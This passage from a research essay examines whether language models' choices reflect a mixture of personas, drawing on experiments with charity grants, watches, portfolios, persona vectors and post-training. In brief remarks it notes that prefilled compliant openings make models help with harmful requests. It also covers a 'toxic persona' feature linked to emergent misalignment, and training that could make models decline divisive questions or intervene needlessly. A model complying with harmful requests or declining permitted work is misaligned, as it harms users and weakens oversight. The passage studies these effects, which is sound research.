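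To test this, they stopped games after four turns and copied them. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was some other word that fitted the clues. Plain models confirmed their own word and rejected the rest in 2–12% of games. The figure rose to 82–98% when the system kept the model's private reasoning between turns, which standard chat systems discard. In a second game, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness, private reasoning helped much less reliably, with success rates from 16% to 82%.

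There is also some evidence from models' internal activations. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two documents that supported conflicting answers and tested whether the activations could be used to predict which document a model would follow. In Qwen, one of the two models tested, the predictions were almost perfect while the model was producing the answer, but much less accurate at the end of the prompt.

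If an unstated preference is like an unstated secret, a persona lasts only to the extent that the text identifies it. Suppose a run starts with equal weights on the 12 rankings of the charity's four options that put A⁺ above A. Once the model has chosen the clinic, A, over the school, B, four of the 12 rankings remain. All four have A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B and differ only in where they place the split grant, C. If we copied the conversation at that point and asked each copy about C, their answers could follow different rankings.

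At that point the unanimity relation, applied to the remaining personas, better describes the model's state, because no run has yet fixed where C ranks. The mixture is better for predicting the next answer, since it gives the probability of each one. Private notes or retained reasoning would strengthen the case that a run has a full ranking, as the mixture assumes, but only if they recorded one.

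### Personas that fade or contradict themselves

An assigned persona can fade over a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, to seven models and held dialogues of more than 100 rounds. As the characters faded, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those they gave with no assigned persona. The instruction to play the character was still in context, since the dialogues fitted easily within the models' limits. Bayes' rule suggests that a persona should instead become more secure as a conversation goes on, because every reply in character is further evidence for it.

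The characters faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character about itself. This could fit a mixture, because a request for a shortbread recipe usually precedes a reply from an ordinary assistant. Each slightly out-of-character reply would then make the next one more likely. The models may also just give less weight to an instruction from much earlier in the conversation.

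Conversations can also pull a model away from its default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how Assistant-like a model's internal activations were over conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations changed little in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Both studies are evidence against the assumption that a run draws one persona and keeps it, but not against a mixture that covers only the first answer of each fresh run.

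Marks and colleagues report a stranger example. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct. It then began its reply by calling the equation incorrect, before reversing itself and apologizing. Under the formula, the reasoning should have left almost no weight on any persona that would go on to call the equation incorrect.

Marks and colleagues suspect that the model combines two beliefs about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "No" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. On this explanation, the model is portraying a single, inconsistent character. If preferences sometimes conflict in the same way, some runs won't have a coherent ranking at all. That would be a problem for both readings, since the unanimity relation also starts from complete rankings. But the same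 researchers point out that models often work hard to stay consistent. If someone else writes a friendly opening to a model's reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model tends to help, even with a harmful request.

### Temperature can hide a mixture

The program that samples from a model can change the choice shares without changing the model. At temperature T, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the answer is a single token, the charity's 60/40 split changes as follows.

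| Temperature | A, clinic grant | B, school grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 (always the most probable token) | 100% | 0% |

Sampling reproduces the persona weights only at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model recommends the clinic in every run, so an observer might conclude that it has one firm preference, even though persona 2 still accounts for 40% of the probability. Identical answers at temperature 0 are therefore not evidence against a mixture.

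The effect of temperature on longer answers depends on their wording, because temperature acts on tokens and not on personas. Suppose persona 1 recommends the clinic and opens with "Clinic", "Medical" or "Healthcare" equally often, while persona 2 recommends the school and always opens with "School". Each clinic opening has a probability of 0.2, for a total of 0.6, and "School" has 0.4. At temperature zero, the model recommends the school every time, because "School" is the most likely single token. At temperature 0.5, it recommends the clinic 43% of the time.

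Temperature can make a genuine mixture fail the tests for one. With weights of 0.4 on A ≻ C ≻ B, 0.3 on B ≻ C ≻ A and 0.3 on C ≻ B ≻ A, the clinic gets 40% of choices at temperature 1 whether or not the split grant is on the menu. At temperature 0.5, adding the split grant raises the clinic's share from 31% to 47%, which breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises another option's share. At temperature 0, adding it takes the clinic from never being chosen to always being chosen. The clinic is the most common first choice but loses to the school when those are the only two options, just as a candidate can win an election because two rivals split the vote. Researchers who want to test a mixture should therefore sample at temperature 1 or read the token probabilities directly.

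Cutoffs that discard improbable tokens can hide a mixture too. Shkolnikov asked two models yes/no questions about a log in the prompt and measured the probabilities of the true and false answers before sampling. The sampling settings removed the false answer in 357 of 480 cases for one model and 449 of 480 for the other. Where the false answer remained possible, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false. In a preference test, cutoffs like these would remove the minority personas' answers and make the unanimity relation look more complete than it is.

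### The menu is part of the prompt

A model reads the options before it answers, so the list of options is evidence about who is speaking, like any other text. Suppose adding the split grant, C, to the list moves the persona weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.7. Neither persona ranks C first, so neither chooses it.

| Menu | Weight of persona 1 | Weight of persona 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
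| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% | not offered |
| {A, B, C} | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

The school's share rises from 40% to 70%, and regularity fails. Both personas keep the same coherent rankings, so the failure doesn't show that either is irrational. The failure also doesn't require an extreme shift in the evidence. The odds of persona 1 go from 3:2 to 3:7, which is what Bayes' rule requires if the change to the longer list is 3.5 times as probable with persona 2 speaking as with persona 1. For example, a list with a compromise on it might sound more like a school board than a hospital fundraiser.

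This is a serious problem for the random utility mixture, whose predictions about larger menus depend on fixed weights. It doesn't affect the strict unanimity relation, which stays the same as long as both personas remain possible. Defenders of the mixture could let the weights vary with the menu, but then the theory would fit any set of choices unless they measured the weights from something other than the choices, such as the reasons the model gives for its answers.

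Two changes to the experiment would reduce the problem. The researcher could name all three grants in both prompts and say which ones are available, so that the texts differ less. The researcher could also establish the persona before showing the menu. If a long backstory has already given persona 1 a weight of 0.99, the same evidence from the menu lowers it only to about 0.97, and the school's share rises from 1% to 3%.

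### Does post-training leave only one persona?

Everything so far assumes that several personas have a real chance of answering. If post-training left only the Assistant, with one complete ranking, the two readings would always agree. Any remaining variation would be noise, which the single-ranking noise model could describe.

Post-training makes models less varied. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model's personality largely independent of the context, because developers want a predictable assistant with one voice. They compared seven models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, human replies were about as predictable to a model as its own output. After tuning, its own output was very predictable, and human replies were much less so.

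*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories that begin "Once upon a time" and classified each by its setting, genre, main character's name and other features. Instruction-tuned models produced much less variety than the models they were built from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed one family of open models through the stages of post-training and located the loss of variety in the trained network itself, not in the practice of writing out reasoning before the answer.

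These results are only indirect evidence about preferences, because one persona can set its stories in many places, and personas that tell the same story can still disagree about clinics and schools. The fading of assigned characters suggests that one persona dominates, but the drift in therapy-like conversations suggests that the model can still take on others.

Marks and colleagues discuss the view that post-training works like the Bayesian update above. If persona 1 is twice as likely as persona 2 to give each of ten training answers, its odds rise from 3:2 to 1,536:1. Persona 2's weight falls below 0.1%, and the mixture becomes almost indistinguishable from a single ranking. The strict unanimity relation still does not rank the clinic against the school, although very few runs would reveal the disagreement. In this case the mixture is a much better guide to behavior.

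But if the training answers are about arithmetic and good manners, and both personas are equally likely to give them, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however long the training lasts. On this view, post-training should remove disagreement mainly on the subjects it covers and on subjects correlated with them. Marks and colleagues think this view goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A small share of the features inside post-trained models have no counterpart in the original models, and the Assistant's preferences affected how Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's account of a coin toss.

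Post-training might also simply sharpen a model's probabilities, as a lower temperature does. A move from 60/40 to 95/5 on the clinic and the school would look the same whether persona 2 had become rare or post-training had shifted probability toward whichever answer was already ahead. Adding a third option could distinguish the two explanations. With the three rankings from the temperature example, sharpening would raise the clinic's share when the split grant was added to the menu, even at a temperature of 1. New persona weights couldn't raise that share if they were the same for both menus.

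## Do language models' choice frequencies fit a mixture of rankings?

If post-training left a model with one persona and one ranking, that ranking should account for nearly all of its choices. In two large experiments, a single fitted ranking predicts most of the answers, which seems to support this. But experiments that measure how often a model gives each answer, not just which answer is more common, show patterns that one ranking with independent noise can't produce. On larger menus, the most demanding test so far also rejects every mixture of rankings with fixed weights.

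### One ranking predicts most choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and counted the answers.

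They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and independent bell-shaped noise with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Larger models fitted better. For the largest, the chance that three sampled preferences formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers.

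Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models. They used four kinds of outcome, which were political policies and lives saved grouped by religion, by country or by animal species. For each model and kind of outcome, they fitted a ranking to part of the data and used it to predict the winners of held-out pairs. The rankings predicted 94.4% of these winners on average and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 cases. They concluded that a single coherent ranking describes each model's choices well.

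This kind of accuracy counts only which option wins each pair, and a persona with more than half the weight decides every winner. In the charity example, persona 1 has a weight of 0.6 and ranks A first, C second and B third. Its ranking alone predicts the winner of all three pairs, even though persona 2 disagrees about every pair and gives 40% of the answers. Zhou and Ackerman also used a temperature of 0, which removes minority answers from the data.

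Many of their pairs were also easy. Most people would rather save 1,000 Buddhists than one, and so would most personas. For a given group, the average rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility was 0.9998. Prediction was least accurate for policies, which have no such obvious order.

The low rate of cycles is better evidence for a single ranking. If three separate runs answered the questions about A, B and C, the two charity personas would produce a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as random answers. The largest models' rate is below 1%, which suggests that they rarely split so evenly over three outcomes at once. But this rate is also consistent with personas that have small weights, and with personas that disagree about only a few of the 500 outcomes.

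Even an accurate ranking may describe only a model's answers to choice questions. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Three AI judges, who didn't know what the sponsor had promised, compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. Work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. When the researchers urged the model to do its best, its work won 76.8% of the time.

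### Frequencies that one ranking can't explain

Chawla and colleagues tested the frequencies themselves. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The people in the car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected human judgments about self-driving cars.

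Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. Each model received every pair in both orders and in four wordings, two of which assigned it a role, such as a professional comedian. The options were labeled with random letters, so a tendency to answer "A" could not favor a particular item.

The researchers then measured how far each set of three items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that every single-ranking noise model satisfies. Chance alone causes some shortfall in a limited sample. To estimate how much, they calculated each item's average win rate and fitted a curve that converts the gap between two win rates into a choice probability. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell, so the test did not depend on the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone formula. They simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and compared the shortfall in the real data with the shortfall in the simulated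 data.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. It remained when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts can't explain it. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

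The effect varied widely. With wording and order fixed, the average shortfall beyond chance was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The smallest effects are weak evidence because the fitted curve only approximates the single-ranking noise model, and works best when the items' scores are close together.

Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" to mean the single-ranking noise model, which they reject. The mixture they propose instead is a random utility mixture in Block and Marschak's sense, so their result is not evidence against the general theory.

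It doesn't rule out every model with one ranking, either. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise be larger for some outcomes than for others, which can break strong stochastic transitivity without any personas. Suppose x has a mean utility of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 3, y has a utility of exactly 1, and z has a mean utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Then x beats y 51% of the time and y beats z 84% of the time, but x beats z only 64% of the time. This model still can't produce a cycle of majorities like the one in the GPT-OSS example.

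### How many rankings, and are they personas?

To see whether several rankings did better, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five components. Each component has a weight, its own Bradley–Terry scores for the 50 items, and its own probability of tossing a coin instead of using them. They summarized the weights πₖ with an effective number of components:

exp(−Σₖ πₖ log πₖ)

This number is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five components share it equally. For the two charity personas, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 1.96.

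| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97† |
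| Humans | 2.57 | | | |

† The fitting procedure did not converge well.

On the moral dilemmas, some components resemble recognizable sets of values. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors sacrificing them to spare law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the largest human one. Gemma 3 12B has about two, but neither matches a human component, and one of them favors sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller, which is harder to attribute to a coherent character.

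The factual questions give a clearer reason not to equate components with personas. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third, and the largest component ranks it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items "structured confusion". Anything that makes a model's answers vary together can appear as a component, including a set of values, a false belief or a misreading of a joke.

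The mixture's predictions are some evidence that its components are more than extra parameters. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the choice frequencies in the remaining one. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. They were small or absent on jokes and city populations, which gives less reason to believe in the extra components there. The researchers attribute the small gains to those two tasks having close to one component, but their own counts for them reach 3.49 and 4.86.

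The two analyses don't always agree. OLMo 3 7B had some of the largest violations of strong stochastic transitivity on half-lives, and Gemma 4 31B had smaller but still significant violations on the moral dilemmas, yet the mixture fit found only one component in each case. Either the fit missed some rankings, or something else caused the violations, possibly noise that is correlated across items. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish such noise from multiple rankings.

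The exact counts are also uncertain. In tests on artificial data, the method worked less well with five components than with fewer, so the counts near 5 are among the least certain. The mixture fit also pooled all the wordings and both orders, unlike the separate checks on transitivity, so some components may reflect differences between the prompts, such as telling the model to be a comedian. Because pairs alone leave the rankings largely undetermined, which components the fit finds depends on the Bradley–Terry formula and its other assumptions.

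### Eighteen watches and 8,807 menus

Chang and colleagues tested the general mixture, which does not limit the number of rankings or assume a form for the noise. They had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose from menus made up of 18 Apple Watches. In the prompt, they told the model that it was spending its own money and would leave with exactly one watch.

The experiment used 8,807 menus, consisting of every pair, every set of three and 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in random order, for a total of about 17.6 million answers per model.

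The test finds the mixture whose choice probabilities are closest to the observed frequencies. To measure the distance between them, it squares the difference for every watch in every menu, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The distance is zero if some mixture fits exactly.

| Model | Distance from the nearest mixture | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 |
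| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 |

The researchers tested whether chance could explain these distances using 10,000 resampled datasets, and reported a p-value of 0.000 for both models. The test therefore rejects every mixture with fixed weights, including the single-ranking noise model. DeepSeek V4 Flash came closer to a mixture than GPT-6 Luna, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

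The misfit is not trivial, although with so many answers even a trivial one could be statistically significant. Spread evenly over the menus, GPT-6 Luna's distance is 13.390/√8,807, or about 0.14 per menu. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from one watch to another in every menu would produce about the same distance. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the equivalent is about 5 points.

### Why pairs and larger menus can disagree

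Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings usually predicts choices better than a single ranking, while Chang and colleagues found that no mixture fits. Both can be true, because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still fail to fit. To fit a mixture, choices from larger menus must also meet restrictions that don't apply to choices from pairs.

The cycle from equal weights on a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b shows how this can happen. Data on the pairs would favor the mixture over any single-ranking noise model. When all three options are on the menu, regularity limits option a's share to at most one third, because a beats c only a third of the time. The same limit applies to b, which beats a only a third of the time, and to c, which beats b only a third of the time. Since the shares add up to 1, every mixture that fits the pairs must give each option exactly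 one third. If the model instead picks option a half the time, no mixture fits both the pairs and the full menu.

Persona weights that depend on the menu could produce that result. If the longer menu raised the weight of a ≻ b ≻ c to one half and lowered the other two to one quarter each, the model would choose a with probability one half. A long list of watches, for example, might read like a price comparison and make the model more likely to sample a bargain hunter persona.

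Inattention could also explain the watch data, without any personas. Suppose a model has one ranking but sometimes fails to attend to the list and picks at random, in 2% of runs with two watches and in 50% with ten. The watch at the bottom of its ranking then gets 1% of choices when paired with the top-ranked watch and 5% on the menu of ten. This violates regularity, because the watch's share rises when options are added.

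A habit of picking the first watch on the list could have this effect only if it grew stronger or weaker as the list got longer. Because the order was random, a constant habit would give every watch an equal chance, as would a mixture with equal weights on all rankings. Sampling at a temperature other than 1 is another possible cause, because it can make a genuine mixture break regularity.

The watch data could help distinguish changing weights from inattention. If only the weights change, a watch that every persona ranks below a particular rival should never be chosen from a menu of any length that includes that rival. If the cause is inattention, such watches should be chosen more often as the menu grows. If a watch loses to a rival in all 2,000 runs, its true chance of beating that rival is at most about 0.15%, at 95% confidence, so a choice rate of even a few percent on a larger menu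 would stand out.

The two experiments also had no models in common and used different tasks. Chawla and colleagues asked models with 7 to 35 billion parameters about morals, jokes and facts, while Chang and colleagues gave two newer models shopping tasks. We therefore don't know whether GPT-6 Luna's choices would fit a mixture if we looked only at pairs of watches, or whether OLMo 3 7B's moral choices would fail to fit one on larger menus.

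Researchers could partly answer this question with existing data by applying Chang and colleagues' test to the 153 pairs of watches alone. They could also apply it to Chawla and colleagues' pairs, but they would have to test subsets of the 50 items because the software handles at most 35 options on a desktop computer. These choices might not fit a mixture. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment on moral principles, which used only pairs, a mixture fitted just 13 of the 60 sets of answers.

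### Adding a portfolio that nobody should want

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, examined how an extra option affects the choice between two others. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token. Buchanan and Foster read the token scores directly for the seven open-weight models and relied mainly on repeated answers for the five commercial ones.

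Buchanan and Foster prove that the way a model turns token scores into probabilities is mathematically identical to the logit formula, with temperature setting the size of the noise. The proof doesn't show that every language model is a random utility chooser by design, because it covers one prompt at a time, and any positive probabilities on a single menu fit the logit formula. The scores depend on the whole prompt, including the menu, so Buchanan and Foster treat it as an empirical question whether the preferences behind the scores stay the same from one menu to the next.

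In many respects, the models' choices were consistent with a single ranking. After the researchers corrected for option order, all 12 models favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When two pairwise choices implied a third, the third agreed with them in 86% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in at least 95% for every other model. A single utility function that rewards return and penalizes risk explained 89–98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores. As with the other single-ranking fits, a high percentage doesn't rule out that a minority of answers came from a different ranking.

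The models did much worse when the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both originals. Under the logit formula, the odds between the original two should stay the same. Buchanan and Foster's index of stability is 1 if the odds don't change and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. It ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change.

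A mixture with fixed weights would also keep these odds the same, provided that every persona likes high returns and dislikes risk, because no persona would choose the new portfolio. However, a large change in the odds can have little effect on behavior. If a model chooses one portfolio 99.9% of the time, a fifteenfold fall in the odds reduces its share only to 98.5%. If the model is evenly split, the same fall reduces the share from 50% to about 6%. Buchanan and Foster report that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that the changes in strength affect choices only when the model is close to indifferent. A mixture of personas would be most useful as an explanation in those cases.

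Gemma 4 31B was tested in both this experiment and Chawla and colleagues'. It had one component on three of the four pairwise tasks, yet its odds changed more than any other model's when the menu grew. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes me-too explanations based on shifting personas less convincing for this model.

Sensitivity to position is a plausible alternative. When the two portfolios were identical, several models, including Gemma 4 31B, almost always chose the same label. No persona could have a reason to prefer one of two identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster found that models with a strong position bias also tended to have less stable odds, and suggest the two problems are related.

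Training a model toward one utility function did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices on new menus matched the target closely. Its stability index rose from 0.920 to 0.948 when the target was close to risk-neutral, but fell to 0.800 when the target was more risk-averse. So a model can follow a specified ranking closely and still react to an option it should ignore.

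### What would support the unanimity reading?

None of these experiments tested the unanimity relation, and their designs make a preferential gap hard to detect. Chang and colleagues' prompt forbids ties and answers such as "it depends". Chawla and colleagues discard answers that don't name one of the options, and Zhou and Ackerman count them as half a vote for each side. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, although a model can answer decisively because the prompt requires it to. Buchanan and Foster's "completeness" score measures only how often the answer is one of the permitted labels.

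The watch result is evidence against the fixed-weight mixture, but not for unanimity. It doesn't contradict the strict unanimity relation, partly because that relation predicts so little. Choice frequencies can support the unanimity reading only if it includes a rule for choosing among undominated options and that rule makes correct predictions.

A first step would be to list the pairs in which a model almost always makes the same choice. If these choices reflect unanimous preferences, they should be transitive and stay the same across wordings and orders, while the choices in the other pairs may change. Chawla and colleagues' data suit this test because they cover every pair under eight conditions.

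The portfolio experiment could provide a sweetening test. Suppose a model is close to evenly split between a safe portfolio and a risky one with a higher return, and the researcher adds one percentage point to the safe portfolio's return. If an extra point clearly changes the model's choices when the risks are equal, but not when they differ, the model is probably not indifferent between the original two portfolios. As with the clinic and the school, though, this result would not show which reading is better.

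Larger menus are more informative. If a model picks with equal chance among undominated options, it may choose one watch more often after another is added, as in the example of the northern and southern clinics. This can happen when the new watch beats several of the first watch's competitors in every pairwise run. Changing weights and inattention also allow such a rise, but give no reason to expect it mainly when the new watch beats those competitors. Chang and colleagues' 8,807 menus include many that differ by a single watch, so researchers could check whether the violations of regularity follow this pattern.

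## Can a model hold several personas at once and withhold a preference when they disagree?

The unanimity relation can describe a model's choices whatever mechanism produces them. But to decline a choice between the clinic and the school because its personas disagree, a model would have to compare their preferences before it answers, and sampling one answer doesn't involve that comparison. It might make this comparison in its internal activations or in its written reasoning, or training might teach it to decline on questions that divide people.

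### One answer doesn't poll the other personas

In the mixture, a run that draws persona 1 answers "clinic", and persona 2's preference for the school doesn't affect that answer. An analyst who collects 1,000 runs will find about 600 answers for the clinic and 400 for the school, and can conclude that the personas disagree. No single run has access to this tally. The unanimity relation is the analyst's summary of the model, and the model doesn't act on it.

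Each run does contain some information about the disagreement, in the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 that the model gives to "clinic" and "school". A developer could change the sampling program so that it draws several answers to the same prompt and prints one only if they all agree. If p is the probability of the clinic, two independent draws disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

For the charity, this system would choose the clinic 36% of the time and the school 16%, and would decline the other 48%. If it drew ten answers, it would decline 99.4% of the time. It would never decline when choosing between the clinic grant with the bonus (A⁺) and without it (A), because both personas want the bonus. The system follows the unanimity relation more closely as it draws more answers.

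*Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) gives a formula for human choice that produces the same result on menus of two options. A person chooses each option with probability equal to the square of its logit probability, and otherwise defers. The formula applies to a single noisy ranking as well as to several personas.

### Persona directions in a model's activations

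Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to character traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy by prompting a model to show the trait in some replies and avoid it in others, averaging the activations over each group, and subtracting the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes makes its replies more sycophantic, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

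Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis by a similar subtraction, taking the difference between the Assistant and the average of many other characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that grew stronger when training on a narrow harmful task made a model misbehave more widely. One, the "toxic persona" feature, is active on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehavior in a model trained on a harmful task.

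These experiments show that a model represents traits other than its usual ones and that these representations affect its behavior, but they don't show that two personas with separate rankings are active at the same time. Marks and colleagues report that models use the same internal features for the Assistant as for other characters. For example, features that are active when people in the training text are sarcastic or secretive make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers inject them. The result is one Assistant with a different manner, and there may be no second character whose opinion could affect the model's answer.

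Suppose researchers had one direction for persona 1 and another for persona 2, and added both. The sum is a single point, and the result depends on what the later layers do with it. They might switch, so that the model answers as just one of the personas. They might blend the personas by averaging the scores each would give every answer. Or they might act as a committee, working out what each persona would choose and declining if the choices differ. The main steering experiments vary one direction at a time, so they don't show which of these happens. *Belief Dynamics* reports S-shaped curves like those a switch would produce, but they came from adding examples to the prompt.

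A blend can look like a committee because it can decline more often when the personas disagree. Suppose the prompt allows the model to decline. Persona 1 would choose the clinic 94% of the time, decline 5% of the time and choose the school 1% of the time. Persona 2 has the same figures with the clinic and the school reversed. A mixture with equal weights declines in 5% of runs. A blend averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which serve as scores in the logit formula, and then rescales. The clinic and the school each have a probability of only 1% under one of the personas, while declining has 5% under both, so the blend declines about 20% of the time. If the personas agreed, it would decline only 5% of the time. The increase occurs because declining is a compromise option, like the split grant, and not because the model has a step that tests whether the personas agree.

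Adding the split grant to the menu could help distinguish the two mechanisms. A blend would switch many of its choices to the split grant. A committee that acts only on a shared favorite would still decline to choose, because neither persona ranks the split grant first.

### Writing out several points of view

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can consult its personas more easily, by writing down what each would choose. These notes stay in the context, where they can affect the final answer. To work as a committee, the model has to describe each persona's view correctly, determine whether the views settle the question, and act on the result.

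Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognize when a preference can't be determined. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model GPT-OSS-120B lists of preferences and asked, for instance, whether someone prefers *a* to *b* or how many people do. Some questions could be answered from the lists, but others couldn't because the lists left out items or comparisons. For those, a reply counted as correct only if it said that the answer couldn't be determined.

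Accuracy was much lower on the undetermined questions, and close to zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list. It was largest when nothing was missing and the model had to work out that the preferences didn't settle the comparison. Counting replies as correct if they named the assumption they relied on left the gap almost unchanged.

One of the tasks closely resembles a disagreement between personas. It gave the models a ranking of single items and asked about bundles of those items. If someone ranks four books, the ranking doesn't settle whether they would rather have the first and fourth or the second and third, since one bundle has the best book and the other avoids the worst. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held nothing else and the other bundle held 20 items. They rarely mentioned that this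 was an assumption. A model that treated disagreements between its own personas this way would settle each one with a rule and report a firm preference.

In another task, models had to determine whether a chain of given comparisons connected item a to item b. Claude and Gemini often ranked the two items when no chain existed. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call the items incomparable when a chain existed. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped Gemini, but it led Claude to choose that answer even when the comparisons settled the question. A model that abstains more often is therefore not necessarily better at recognizing when the comparisons leave the order undecided.

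Newer models are much better at this. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, set what amounts to a unanimity rule as a task. In one version, the prompt leaves out part of someone's preferences, and the model must either act or ask a question. It should act if the following set contains at least one action, and ask if the set is empty:

R = ⋂ Γ(p), over all complete rankings p that fit the known preferences

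Here Γ(p) is the set of actions acceptable under ranking p, and ⋂ means that an action must be in every such set. If we replace the possible rankings with the two charity personas and count only a persona's favorite as acceptable, the rule selects A⁺ from {A⁺, A} and calls for a question on {A, B} and {A, B, C}. This is stricter than allowing any undominated option, which would permit every option on the last two menus.

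GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 93% of 4,320 tasks, which also included unclear objectives and impossible requests. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 were needless interventions on tasks where it should simply have acted. Li and colleagues built pairs of closely matched tasks in which one called for action and the other for a question or a change to the constraints. Astra got both decisions right on 77% of the pairs, and on 98% when they spelled out what the answer had to contain.

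Current models can therefore follow a unanimity rule when the task supplies the preferences. Applying one to their own personas is a further step. A model writes every persona's opinion in the same run, so whichever persona is writing may describe the others badly or leave them out. A single cautious persona may also list several views out of habit and then decide alone. Researchers could check by comparing the opinions a model writes for each persona with the choices it makes when prompted as each persona separately.

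### Rewarding a model for declining

Developers can also train a model to decline or hedge. Suppose human raters judge answers about the clinic and the school, and 60% of them favor the clinic. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the rater agrees with it and 0 if not, while declining always gets 0.7. Always choosing the clinic would average 0.6, so training favors declining. On a question where 80% of raters agree, training favors the majority's answer.

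The trained model would decline on questions that divide the raters, much as a committee of raters would. But the comparison between opinions happened during training, so when the model answers, it only has to recognize that kind of question. A single persona who avoids divisive topics can do that. The model would decline even if all its own personas preferred the clinic.

### What people do when they may defer

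Most tests of model preferences force a choice, so a model with a preferential gap has to pick an option, as it would if it had a preference or were indifferent.

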